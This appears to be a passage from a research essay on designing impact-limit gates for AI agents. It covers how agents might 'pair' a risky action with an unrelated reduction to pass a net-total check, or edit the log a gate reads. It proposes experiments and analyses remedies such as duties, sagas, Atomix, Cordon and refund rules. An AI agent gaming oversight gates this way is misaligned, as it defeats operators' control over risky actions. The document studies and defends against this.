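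For agents already in use, planning and adaptation after a refusal seem more likely to lead to pairing than training does, because an operator can add a gate to a model that somebody else trained. Training would matter more if developers also included a gate in the realistic software environments where they train agents, because an agent that occasionally discovered pairing could then learn to do it habitually.

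### An experiment that would test pairing

A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks under two gates. The tasks could take place in a simulated company with no access to real systems. Each would require a risky action that measures 14 against a limit of 10. The company's files would also contain old clutter, such as an expired public link. Removing the link would measure −8 but would not help complete the task.

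One gate would keep a running net total, so an agent that removed the link first could then take the risky action at 6. The other would use gross accounting, so removing the link would not help. The researchers would count how often the agent removed the link under each gate. They need the gross gate for comparison because some agents remove the link even when it doesn't help them. If an agent removed the link in 30% of runs under the net gate and 9% under the gross gate, pairing would account for about 21 of the 30 percentage points.

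The agent would also need some way to tell the gates apart. If it weren't told either gate's rule, it would behave the same under both until it had removed a link and seen what happened next. The researchers could therefore run three versions. In the first, the agent is told the gate's rule at the start, which tests planning. In the second, each refusal includes the current total and the limit, which tests adaptation within a task. In the third, refusals include no explanation, and the agent works through a series of tasks, which tests whether it learns from earlier ones.

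The researchers would have to record other responses to a refusal separately. Suppose the risky action is deleting a database table:

| Response | Example | Does it depend on credit for reductions? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | sends the same command again | no |
| Rewording | sends the same deletion in a different form | no |
| Splitting | deletes the table in two parts | no |
| Taking a safer route | archives the table instead | no |
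| Pairing | removes the old link, then tries the deletion again | yes |
| Giving up | reports that it can't finish the task | no |

The net gate's credit for compensating actions should make only pairing more common. An agent might also give up or split the deletion less often under the net gate, but only because it had found that pairing worked.

If pairing is rare, researchers would need many runs to detect a difference between the gates. For example, if agents removed the link in 5% of runs under the gross gate and 10% under the net gate, researchers would need about 430 runs with each gate for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also need to vary the tasks, since repeating one task would show only how the agent handles that task.

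The researchers could test more closely when agents pair actions by making two changes. First, they could offer a safe way of doing the task in half of the runs and vary how much work it takes. If agents weigh pairing against other routes, they should remove the link less often when the safe route is easy. Second, the researchers could replace the option of removing the link with that of backing up the table the agent wants to delete. An agent that made backups but didn't remove the link would be using compensation as a designer intends, while one that took each action equally often would be responding only to the credit.

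Researchers could test the effect of training by training one copy of a model under each gate and then testing both copies under both gates. If the copy trained under the net gate kept removing links under the gross gate, it would have learned a habit that no longer helped it, but if it stopped after a few refusals, it would have learned something closer to the rule. A copy that never removed links in training might never have tried it, so researchers should also give some copies a few examples of successful pairs and see whether further training strengthens or weakens the behaviour.

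## What happened when human organisations faced net limits

Factories and banks worked under net limits long before AI agents did. American air-pollution law lets a factory subtract earlier emission cuts from the emissions of new equipment, and the French bank Société Générale limited a trading desk's purchases minus its sales. In both cases, people could keep a risky action within the limit by adding something that lowered the total. The factories' emission cuts were lawful and often real, but one of the bank's traders offset real trades with fictitious ones.

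### Netting under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act requires the owner of a large factory or power plant to get a permit before making a change that would significantly raise its emissions. The permit programme, New Source Review, can require the best available pollution controls, so an owner may save money by avoiding it. Netting lets a firm avoid the strict limits on new sources by cutting emissions from its own existing ones. Hahn and Hester (1987) favoured giving firms more of this kind of flexibility. Pollution control was costing about $18 billion a year, and they cited economic studies suggesting that cheaper strategies could have made the air just as clean.

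*Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, a US federal regulation, sets out the calculation for areas that already meet national air standards. It gives each pollutant its own threshold, such as 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides and 0.6 for lead. Step 1 measures the increase in emissions from the project. If that increase reaches the threshold, Step 2 adds the plant's other recent increases and subtracts its recent decreases. The project needs full review only if it reaches the threshold at both steps.

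Suppose a factory wants to add a boiler that could emit 70 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Two years ago it added a generator, and three years ago it closed a furnace that the boiler doesn't replace. (The figures in this section's examples are invented unless they name a source.)

| Change | Nitrogen oxides, tons per year |
|---|---|
| New boiler | +70 |
| Generator added two years ago | +10 |
| Furnace closed three years ago | −45 |
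| Net increase | +35 |

The boiler is over the threshold at Step 1, but the net increase at Step 2 is only 35 tons, so the factory avoids full review. If it added a 45-ton unit the next year, the net increase would be 80 tons, because the boiler would now count as a recent increase. Step 2 therefore uses a running net total, which lets the factory store credit. If the factory had closed two such furnaces, it could have added a boiler of almost 120 tons and still avoided full review.

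The owner could also reduce the boiler's own emissions. A new unit's emissions are calculated as if it always ran at maximum capacity, but enforceable limits on its operating hours lower that figure. Halving the hours would bring the boiler down to 35 tons, and it would pass Step 1 without compensating reductions elsewhere.

### Which reductions count

Stored credit expires because Step 2 counts only changes made between five years before construction starts and the day the new emissions begin. If the furnace had closed six years before construction, the total would be 80 and the boiler would need full review. Closing the furnace after the boiler had started running would also not count.

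The reduction must be in the same pollutant at the same site and have about the same significance for public health as the increase. These conditions rule out most of the unrelated improvements that could offset a harm under a gate with a single overall score. Regulators also won't count a reduction they already relied on when issuing the plant a permit that is still in force.

A factory gets no credit for obeying the law. If the furnace emitted 45 tons but the law allowed only 30, closing it earns 30 tons of credit, and the net increase rises to 50 tons. Barry and Cullity's boater similarly got no credit for an extraction already owed to the town. The reduction must also be enforceable from the time construction begins, so the owner can't lawfully reopen the furnace after installing the boiler.

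The rule is looser about the baseline. A factory owner may calculate a unit's past emissions from any 24 consecutive months in the preceding ten years, while a power plant owner may look back only five years. If the furnace emitted 45 tons a year when business was good and 25 in its last two years, the owner can use the busier period. Using the 25-ton figure, the net increase would be 55 tons and the boiler would need full review. Chen's insurance contracts for AI agents fix the safe default in advance to prevent this kind of choice.

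### Decreases within a single project

A November 2020 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also lets owners count a project's own decreases at Step 1. Suppose the project combines the 70-ton boiler with a 35-ton cut at another unit. The increase is 35 tons, so the project passes at Step 1 and the factory doesn't have to add up its other recent changes. If those changes had added 30 tons, the total at Step 2 would have been 65 tons.

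The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and other petitioners challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. They argue in their brief that the rule unlawfully allows changes that raise emissions for years to go unreviewed. Whether or not the rule is lawful, the example shows that a project can pass without anyone counting the plant's earlier emissions increases.

In May 2024, the EPA proposed requiring that decreases counted at Step 1 also be enforceable, but it withdrew the proposal in July 2025. As of July 2026, the regulation still counted both increases and decreases at Step 1 and required enforceability only at Step 2. *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) summarises another proposal, which would let owners who do not yet have a permit build parts of a plant that emit nothing.

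### What netting does to emissions

A non-exhaustive search found no count of how often plants have used netting and no measurement of its effect on air quality. This may be partly because projects that avoid full review leave fewer public records. The proposal that the EPA withdrew would have required more recordkeeping and reporting for smaller modifications.

Netting's likely effect on emissions depends on what the owner would have done without it. Suppose full review would have cut the boiler's emissions from 70 tons to 20. If the furnace was going to close anyway, the two would have emitted 20 tons under full review, compared with 70 under netting, so netting adds 50 tons. But if the owner closed the furnace only to earn the credit, it would have kept running under full review. The two would then have emitted 65 tons, compared with 70 under netting, so netting adds 5 tons.

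The regulation treats both closures alike. None of its conditions for a creditable reduction asks whether the owner would have made the reduction anyway.

A related programme gives some idea of how much credit may come from closures. In areas that don't meet the air standards, new and expanding plants need offset credits from reductions at existing ones. The Environmental Law Institute reports that brokers estimated 80% of these credits came from shutdowns, and some of those sources would presumably have closed anyway. However, the institute found that the strict offset rules typically produced significant environmental benefits, with a net reduction of perhaps 30 or 40%. Netting is more permissive, since a project may raise a plant's emissions by any amount below the threshold.

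### Fictitious trades at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Société Générale desk whose traders were supposed to carry little net risk. The *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), a provisional French government report, explains that his job was to manage two portfolios of similar size and composition, so that a loss on one would be roughly balanced by a gain on the other. The bank therefore expected the net risk to be small even if both portfolios were large. According to the bank's own inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), the desk's net position was limited to €125 million.

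The inquiry found that Kerviel had instead made large bets on which way the market would move, and had recorded fictitious trades in the opposite direction. Suppose a trader buys contracts worth €1,000 million. The bank's records could then show any of the following, in millions of euros:

| What the trader does | Recorded net position | Recorded gross position | Real net position |
|---|---|---|---|
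| Buys only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buys, and sells the same amount | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Buys, and records a fictitious sale | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The recorded net position is zero whether the sale is real or fictitious. The gross position is also the same in both cases, but at €2,000 million it would give someone a reason to check that the sale exists. A trader can't use a fictitious sale to get under a gross limit either, because it raises the gross total.

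*Mission Green* counted 947 fictitious trades that cancelled positions in the bank's records. Kerviel's hidden positions reached about €140 million in August 2006 and €28 billion by the end of June 2007. He closed that position in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed it in November. In January 2008 he built one of €49 billion, nearly 400 times the desk's limit. The bank discovered it on 20 January and closed it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. Kerviel's hidden trades had made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the overall loss was €4.9 billion.

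### Why the gross position drew less attention

France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. In its decision (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008), the regulator noted that the desk had no limits on gross positions, or on positions opened and closed within a day. The bank argued that net limits were suitable for controlling market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. The regulator accepted that they could be, but pointed out that they don't reveal very large trades. Such trades commit the bank to large sums and so carry a serious operational risk (the risk of loss from error, fraud or failed controls).

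Kerviel's manager compared the desk's net position with the limit, and the bank's investigators judged that he did this satisfactorily. The comparison failed because the recorded position was false. In October 2007, the desk exceeded its limit by €10 million because Kerviel had left positions in three companies' shares uncovered. The bank's risk department noticed this breach but not the hidden position of about €30 billion. The manager still didn't look into the cause of the breach. The regulator found that breaches were common at the desk and that staff treated the limits more as warnings than as binding rules.

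The bank discovered the fraud while calculating its counterparty risk, the risk that the other party to a trade won't pay. The fictitious trades had hidden market risk by lowering the recorded net position, but some of them also made the bank appear to have an enormous exposure to one outside firm. Staff asked that firm about the trades and learned that they were fictitious.

The net limit made Kerviel's position easier to hide, but it was only one of several failures. A gross limit might have exposed the fraud sooner. *Mission Green* lists checks on large positions among several missing controls that would probably have done so. But staff had already failed to follow up other warnings. In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about Kerviel's strategy and mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. His trades triggered 93 alerts in all, according to *Kerviel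 acted alone, SG report finds*. The bank's investigators put much of the blame on weak supervision, and the regulator also criticised understaffing and poor computer security.

### What carries over to AI agents

The factory owner and the trader each had a reason to choose the compensation that cost them least. An owner could count a furnace closure that was going to happen anyway. A real opposite trade would have removed both Kerviel's risk and the profit he hoped for, whereas a fictitious one removed neither. An AI agent under a net limit would have the same choice between a real reduction and an easier one that only satisfies the gate, because the net is calculated the same way whoever is acting.

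Access to the records also matters for AI agents. The Commission bancaire found that traders on Kerviel's desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's software. An agent that can edit the log its gate reads is in a similar position. An agent without such access can't copy Kerviel's method directly, though it could still look for real but irrelevant reductions, as a factory might if the rules allowed credit across pollutants.

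The people's motives are a weaker guide to AI agents' behaviour. The bank's investigators found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled money, but his hidden trades raised his official earnings and so the bonus he could hope for. An owner who avoids full review may avoid paying for new pollution controls. An agent has no bonus or profits of its own, so it has a comparable reason to offset only if its task or training favours getting past the gate.

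People also had time and knowledge that an agent may lack. An owner can read the regulation and plan a closure years before a project. Kerviel had years to build up his positions, and the bank stressed that he had previously worked in the unit that checks trades. An agent may have only a few minutes, and a refusal that doesn't explain the rule. But an operator can run the same agent on thousands of tasks, so a method it rarely finds could still appear many times.

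These cases also do not show how often people exploit net limits. Kerviel closed enormous positions twice in 2007 without being caught, and if he had stopped in November, there might never have been an inquiry. Other frauds may have gone undiscovered, so the known cases probably leave out some successful ones. They also leave out everyone who kept to the rules. After discovering Kerviel's fraud, the bank searched its trading businesses in Europe, the Americas and Asia for similar frauds and found none, although it looked only for the techniques he had used and the warning signs from his case.

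## How a gate can allow clean-up without selling permission

If a gate gives an agent credit for reducing impact, the agent can use that credit to do something risky. A gate that gives no credit avoids this, but then the agent gains no extra room under its limit by cleaning up after itself. Similarly, an agent with a loose limit gains nothing by closing the front door on its way to the store.

Suppose some clean-up lowers the measured impact by $m$ and takes effort worth $e$ points. The gate credits a share $k$ of the reduction, and one more unit of headroom is worth $\lambda$ points to the agent. The agent cleans up for the sake of headroom only if

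$$k \lambda m > e$$

If $k$ is zero, it never does. If $k$ is above zero, it does so only when it has another use for the headroom, because otherwise $\lambda$ is zero. In the earlier example of the old public link, an agent with plenty of headroom leaves the link up even if the gate offers full credit, while one close to its limit removes it and spends the credit on deploying a program. Credit therefore produces clean-up mainly when the agent is about to replace the risk it removes. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they name a source.)

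A designer can break the connection between clean-up and permission by giving the agent a different reason to clean up, by having other software do the cleaning, or by restricting what the credit can be used for.

### Clean-up as a condition of approval

A gate can attach a duty to an approval. For example, it might let an agent open a port for a file transfer on condition that the agent closes it within two hours. The gate keeps a list of outstanding duties, checks directly whether the port is closed, and doesn't accept the task as finished while a duty remains. If the finished task earns 50 points and closing the port takes 1 point of effort, the agent nets 49 points by closing it and nothing by leaving it open. This incentive doesn't depend on how much headroom the agent has.

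Closing the port doesn't give the agent any extra room for risk, so the agent can't save the reduction for later or use it to offset a risky action. The duty also makes clear that the agent already owed the reduction. Barry and Cullity gave the same reason for denying the boater credit for an extraction the town had paid for.

However, someone has to write a suitable duty for each kind of action, and a duty that the agent cannot complete may hold up good work. For example, if the server goes offline before the agent can close the port, a person has to be able to waive the duty. Duties also fail when the agent stops early. After a crash or an expired session, the port stays open even if the reward is withheld.

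### Compensating transactions

A crashed agent would matter less if other software carried out the clean-up, and databases have long had a method for this. A transaction is a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. The database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours or days can keep other users waiting. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) looked for a way to handle these long transactions.

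Their example is a customer who reserves seats on several flights, pausing after each one. Locking every flight until the customer finishes would stop other people from booking. They instead divide the work into short transactions $T_1$ to $T_n$, and the programmer supplies a compensating transaction $C_i$ that undoes the effect of $T_i$. The whole sequence is a saga, and the system guarantees that it will run in one of two ways:

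$$T_1, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j,\ C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

The customer gets all the seats, or the system cancels the ones already reserved, starting with the most recent.

The compensating transaction reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old record. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the saga adds one, and three other people book before the saga fails. The count is now 44. The compensating transaction subtracts one and leaves 43, because resetting the count to 40 would erase the other three bookings. In this case, 43 is also the inaction baseline, the count if the customer had never booked.

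Compensation does not always restore the baseline so closely. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* says that compensation guarantees only a consistent database, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the original transaction. For example, if a booking fills a flight and another traveller takes a train instead, cancelling the booking later doesn't put that traveller on the plane. A gate that treated every compensation as a complete return to the baseline would give some compensations too much credit.

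A compensating transaction can also fail, for example because it tries to read a file that doesn't exist. The system then can neither finish the saga nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying a second version of the step that works differently, or having a programmer repair the fault by hand, which they admit is inelegant. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for programmers, recommends writing each compensating step so that repeating it does no harm. It also warns that the logic is hard to generalise, so somebody has to write it for each application.

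### Approving a risky step with its reversal

A gate can adapt this structure to changes that should always be temporary. The agent proposes opening the port, transferring the files and closing the port as a single unit, and the gate approves the whole unit or none of it. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, closes the port even if the agent has stopped. Unlike a saga, which compensates only after a failure, this arrangement reverses the step every time.

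The agent can no longer get a risky step approved by promising a reversal and then not carrying it out. The gate must also require that the second step reverse the effect of the first. Otherwise, an agent could get a payment approved by bundling it with an unrelated improvement, such as removing an old link. A saga already ties each step to its own compensating transaction, and a gate could require the same pairing before the step begins.

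The charge for the unit has to include harm that may occur before the reversal, such as an intrusion during the two hours the port is open. The agent also has to know its steps in advance, which is difficult when it is diagnosing a fault. And a scheduled reversal can be wrong by the time it runs, for example if another team has started using the port and closing it would cut them off.

Requiring review of a change is a more flexible way to keep an action reversible. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) describes controls for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. One policy blocks agents from deleting deployed programs and tells them to propose the change for review instead, which leaves a history that people can use to reverse it. Read literally, the policy also stops an agent from directly deleting a test program it deployed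 itself, so it slows clean-up as well as damage. Narasimha reports no measurements.

### Holding effects back

A runtime for agents can't rely on compensation alone, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that handles each effect according to whether it can be undone or delayed. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The runtime makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the runtime cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

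Before anything becomes final, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction, and Atomix rejects any effect added later. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, so that two agents changing one booking don't overwrite each other.

The researchers tested recovery on retail tasks from τ-bench by making tool calls fail at random. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, or 57%. Most alternatives completed between 0 and 7%, but one that restored a saved state and replayed the steps completed 16, effectively a tie. Atomix did better than that method at holding back irreversible messages in a test with 500 trials per method, where the agent prepared a message that should not go out because the transaction later failed or lost its approval.

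| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saved state and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 messages it should have sent. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The result for misclassified messages shows how much the protection depends on whoever labels the tools.

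*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an entire task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a temporary copy that nobody else sees, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which, so it can trace a secret key from a log file into a summary and from there into a message to colleagues, even though each step looks routine on its own. When the task ends, Cordon checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them all.

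The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a risk. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in every one. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows centred on the kinds of risk Cordon was designed to catch, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle other risks. On small sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon did not measurably reduce success (90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% for both on Terminal-Bench). The average risky workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 under a policy of approving every request, including the wait for approval.

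In one of the workflows, the dangerous action is a clean-up. The agent runs a command that deletes files inside a folder it is allowed to use, but the command would delete far too many. Cordon holds the deletions and cancels them because the number exceeds its limit. A gate therefore has to check clean-up like any other action, even if its designers want to encourage clean-up.

Staging removes part of the dilemma. If a temporary file never leaves the staged copy, the runtime can discard it without the agent's help, and the gate has no impact to add or subtract. But both systems cover only calls that pass through them, and some effects have to be real to be useful. For example, a port in a private copy of a server can't receive files from outside. Staging alone doesn't prevent pairing either. If the final check used a net total, an agent could put action A (+14) and action B (−8) in the same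 transaction and pass with a total of 6.

### Refunds tied to the original charge

When an effect has already taken place, a gate can refund some of the charge for it. Let $c$ be the original charge, and let $\ell$ be the loss that remains after verified clean-up, including any harm done in the meantime. The refund is

$$\max(c - \ell,\ 0)$$

Since $\ell$ is never negative, the refund can't exceed the charge. If the gate charged 8 units for publishing a file of customer records, and the remaining loss is 3 after the agent takes the file down, the agent gets back 5.

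The gate should base $\ell$ on evidence that the agent doesn't control. Mohammadi regards settlement receipts, such as a bank's record of a returned payment, as the only reliable evidence of how much recovery achieved. Atomix labels each cancellation as clean, leaked or unresolved, and a ledger could give the refund only if the label was "clean".

With this rule, an agent can't build up credit by fixing faults it didn't cause, because it was never charged for them. Nor can it create a problem, be charged 3 units, and then claim 8 for solving it. But the gate gives the agent no reason to fix other people's faults, even serious ones. Refunds may also arrive late, since a bank can take days to return a payment.

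The rule fails in the headroom example, where the agent had completed a job measuring 9 and needed 5 more units for another job. Reversing the first job is a real and verifiable reduction, so a capped refund still rewards the agent for destroying its work. The gate therefore also needs a rule that reversing a result the user asked for earns no refund. The agent then finishes with 48 points if it reverses the job and 50 if it doesn't. Unlike the lasting reward considered earlier, this rule works whatever the next job is worth.

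Refusing to refund headroom for finished results has a drawback when users change their minds. If a user cancels an order and the supplier accepts the cancellation, the company no longer faces that loss, but the agent's headroom stays reduced. The gate could refund the headroom when the user withdraws the request, as long as the withdrawal comes from the user and not from the agent's report of what the user wants.

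### Separate limits for different harms

A gate can keep separate totals for exposed records, lost data and money, as US air-pollution rules do for different pollutants. An agent then can't gain permission to delete a database by removing a public link, however much that reduces exposure.

A designer has to choose a number for every limit, and agents can reach several limits at once. Five limits that each allow a moderate loss may together permit a disaster, so the gate may also need a cap on the combined loss that doesn't let gains in one category offset losses in another. Separate limits also fail when an unrelated improvement falls in the same category as the harm. For example, backing up one database reduces the risk of lost data, but it doesn't make deleting a different database safer.

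### Requiring the safeguard first

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which hides a risky tool until the agent has met certain conditions. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't see the tool for sending one. Each tool $i$ has a list $R_i$ of facts it needs in order to run and a list $\alpha_i$ of facts that authorise its use. If $s_t$ is the set of facts established by step $t$, a risky tool can appear only when

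$$R_i \subseteq s_t \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_i \subseteq s_t$$

It must also lie on the best route to the goal. The method scores a route by adding its number of steps to a weighted total of its tools' risks, which are 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. With the default weight of 2, one high-risk call counts as much as eight extra steps. Only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a verification tool, can establish an authorising fact, so a malicious email can't establish one by claiming that the user has agreed.

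A designer could use this method to allow deletion only after a backup has been verified. Removing an old link couldn't substitute for the backup, because the gate checks for a specific fact and doesn't add up points. The gate resembles Zabolotnii's mandatory checks, except that the agent doesn't see the deletion tool until the check passes.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the method eliminated both unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and the high-risk calls that attackers tried to induce, while agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation. Tests with seven hosted language models showed the same pattern. The defence failed when the researchers let injected text forge the facts that grant authorisation.

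People have to write and check the lists for every tool. Iyer and Babu had two people label the risks and used the higher label whenever they disagreed, which is cautious but may hide useful tools. The method also doesn't stop an agent from misusing an authorised tool or calling it with the wrong details. For example, an agent could back up one table and delete another unless the authorising fact named the table.

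Their formula for updating the state adds new facts after each step but never removes old ones, so the state would still record a backup that the agent had since deleted. A gate that used this method for backups would have to remove the record once the backup was deleted, or check for the backup again just before the agent deletes the original data, as Zabolotnii's contract does.

### The two running examples under a combined gate

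The remedies work better together than separately, but the combined gate described here is derived and has not been tested. The Atomix and Cordon experiments included neither impact limits nor refunds. The gate keeps separate limits, requires safeguards before risky tools become available, and attaches duties to temporary effects. The runtime carries out those duties where it can. The gate refunds verified recovery up to the original charge and gives no refund for undoing a requested result.

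In the headroom example, the agent keeps the first job, and the gate refuses the second or refers it to a person. Suppose 5 of the first job's 9 units came from a temporary copy of customer records that nobody needs any more, and which the agent has a duty to delete. After the gate verifies the deletion, it retains 1 unit for the time the copy existed and refunds 4, so the total falls from 9 to 5. The refund is due only because the original charge didn't assume the copy would be deleted. The second job then brings the total to 10, exactly the limit, so the gate can allow it while the first job stays in place. The agent gained headroom only by removing something that neither job needed.

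The result for the pair depends on what actions A and B are. As before, A measures 14 and earns 50 points, B takes effort worth 3 points, and the limit is 10.

| A | B | What the gate does | Agent's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays a supplier | removes an old link that someone else created | refuses A, still at 14 | 0 |
| pays a supplier | removes a link that the agent created | refunds part of the link's charge and refuses A, still at 14 | 0 |
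| deletes a table | backs up the same table | verifies the backup, then allows A at 6 | 47 |
| opens a port | closes the port | approves both as a unit if the charge is 10 or less | 47 or 0 |

The port is the difficult case. Suppose the loss is 6 if the runtime closes the port on time and 14 if it doesn't. A cautious gate might charge the 95th percentile of the loss, as Mohammadi's ledger does. If the runtime fails to close the port 2% of the time, the charge is 6 and the gate approves the unit. If it fails 10% of the time, the charge is 14 and the gate refuses. The agent's proposal is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on an estimate of how reliable the reversal is.

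### Pricing recovery and deciding what belongs to the task

That estimate needs a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that closing fails less than 5% of the time, the operator would need about 59 consecutive closings without a failure, because a process that fails 5% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of producing such a run. Many operators won't have that many records for an unusual action. Even a long record may mislead if the reversal tends to fail in the same emergencies that make it necessary, as when an attacker deletes both the data and the backup. According to Mohammadi, the central open problem for the irreversibility budget is how to allow for such connections when cautiously setting how much of the budget each action uses.

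Someone must also decide which effects belong to the task. If a user asks an agent to publish a report, a public link is the requested result. If the user asks the agent to send the report to an auditor and it does so by creating a public link, the link is incidental, and the agent should remove it after the auditor has the file. The action and its measured impact are the same in both cases.

If the gate wrongly labels the published report's link as incidental, it will have the link removed, which destroys finished work just as the agent on the conveyor belt did. If it wrongly labels the auditor's link as a requested result, the agent will have no duty to remove the link and will regain no headroom by doing so. The agent shouldn't choose the label, because it could regain headroom by describing a finished result as incidental.

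Neither transaction system supplies this judgement. Mohammadi and colleagues leave checks on meaning to a function the operator writes. Cordon is designed to compare a task's effects with the user's current intent, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that it can judge meaning completely.

A gate could ask the user whether an effect should remain after the task ends. The question is easy to answer for one public link, but a long task may leave dozens of lasting effects. Claude Code's users approved the vast majority of its old permission prompts, so people facing a long list of these questions might also say yes to most of them out of habit.
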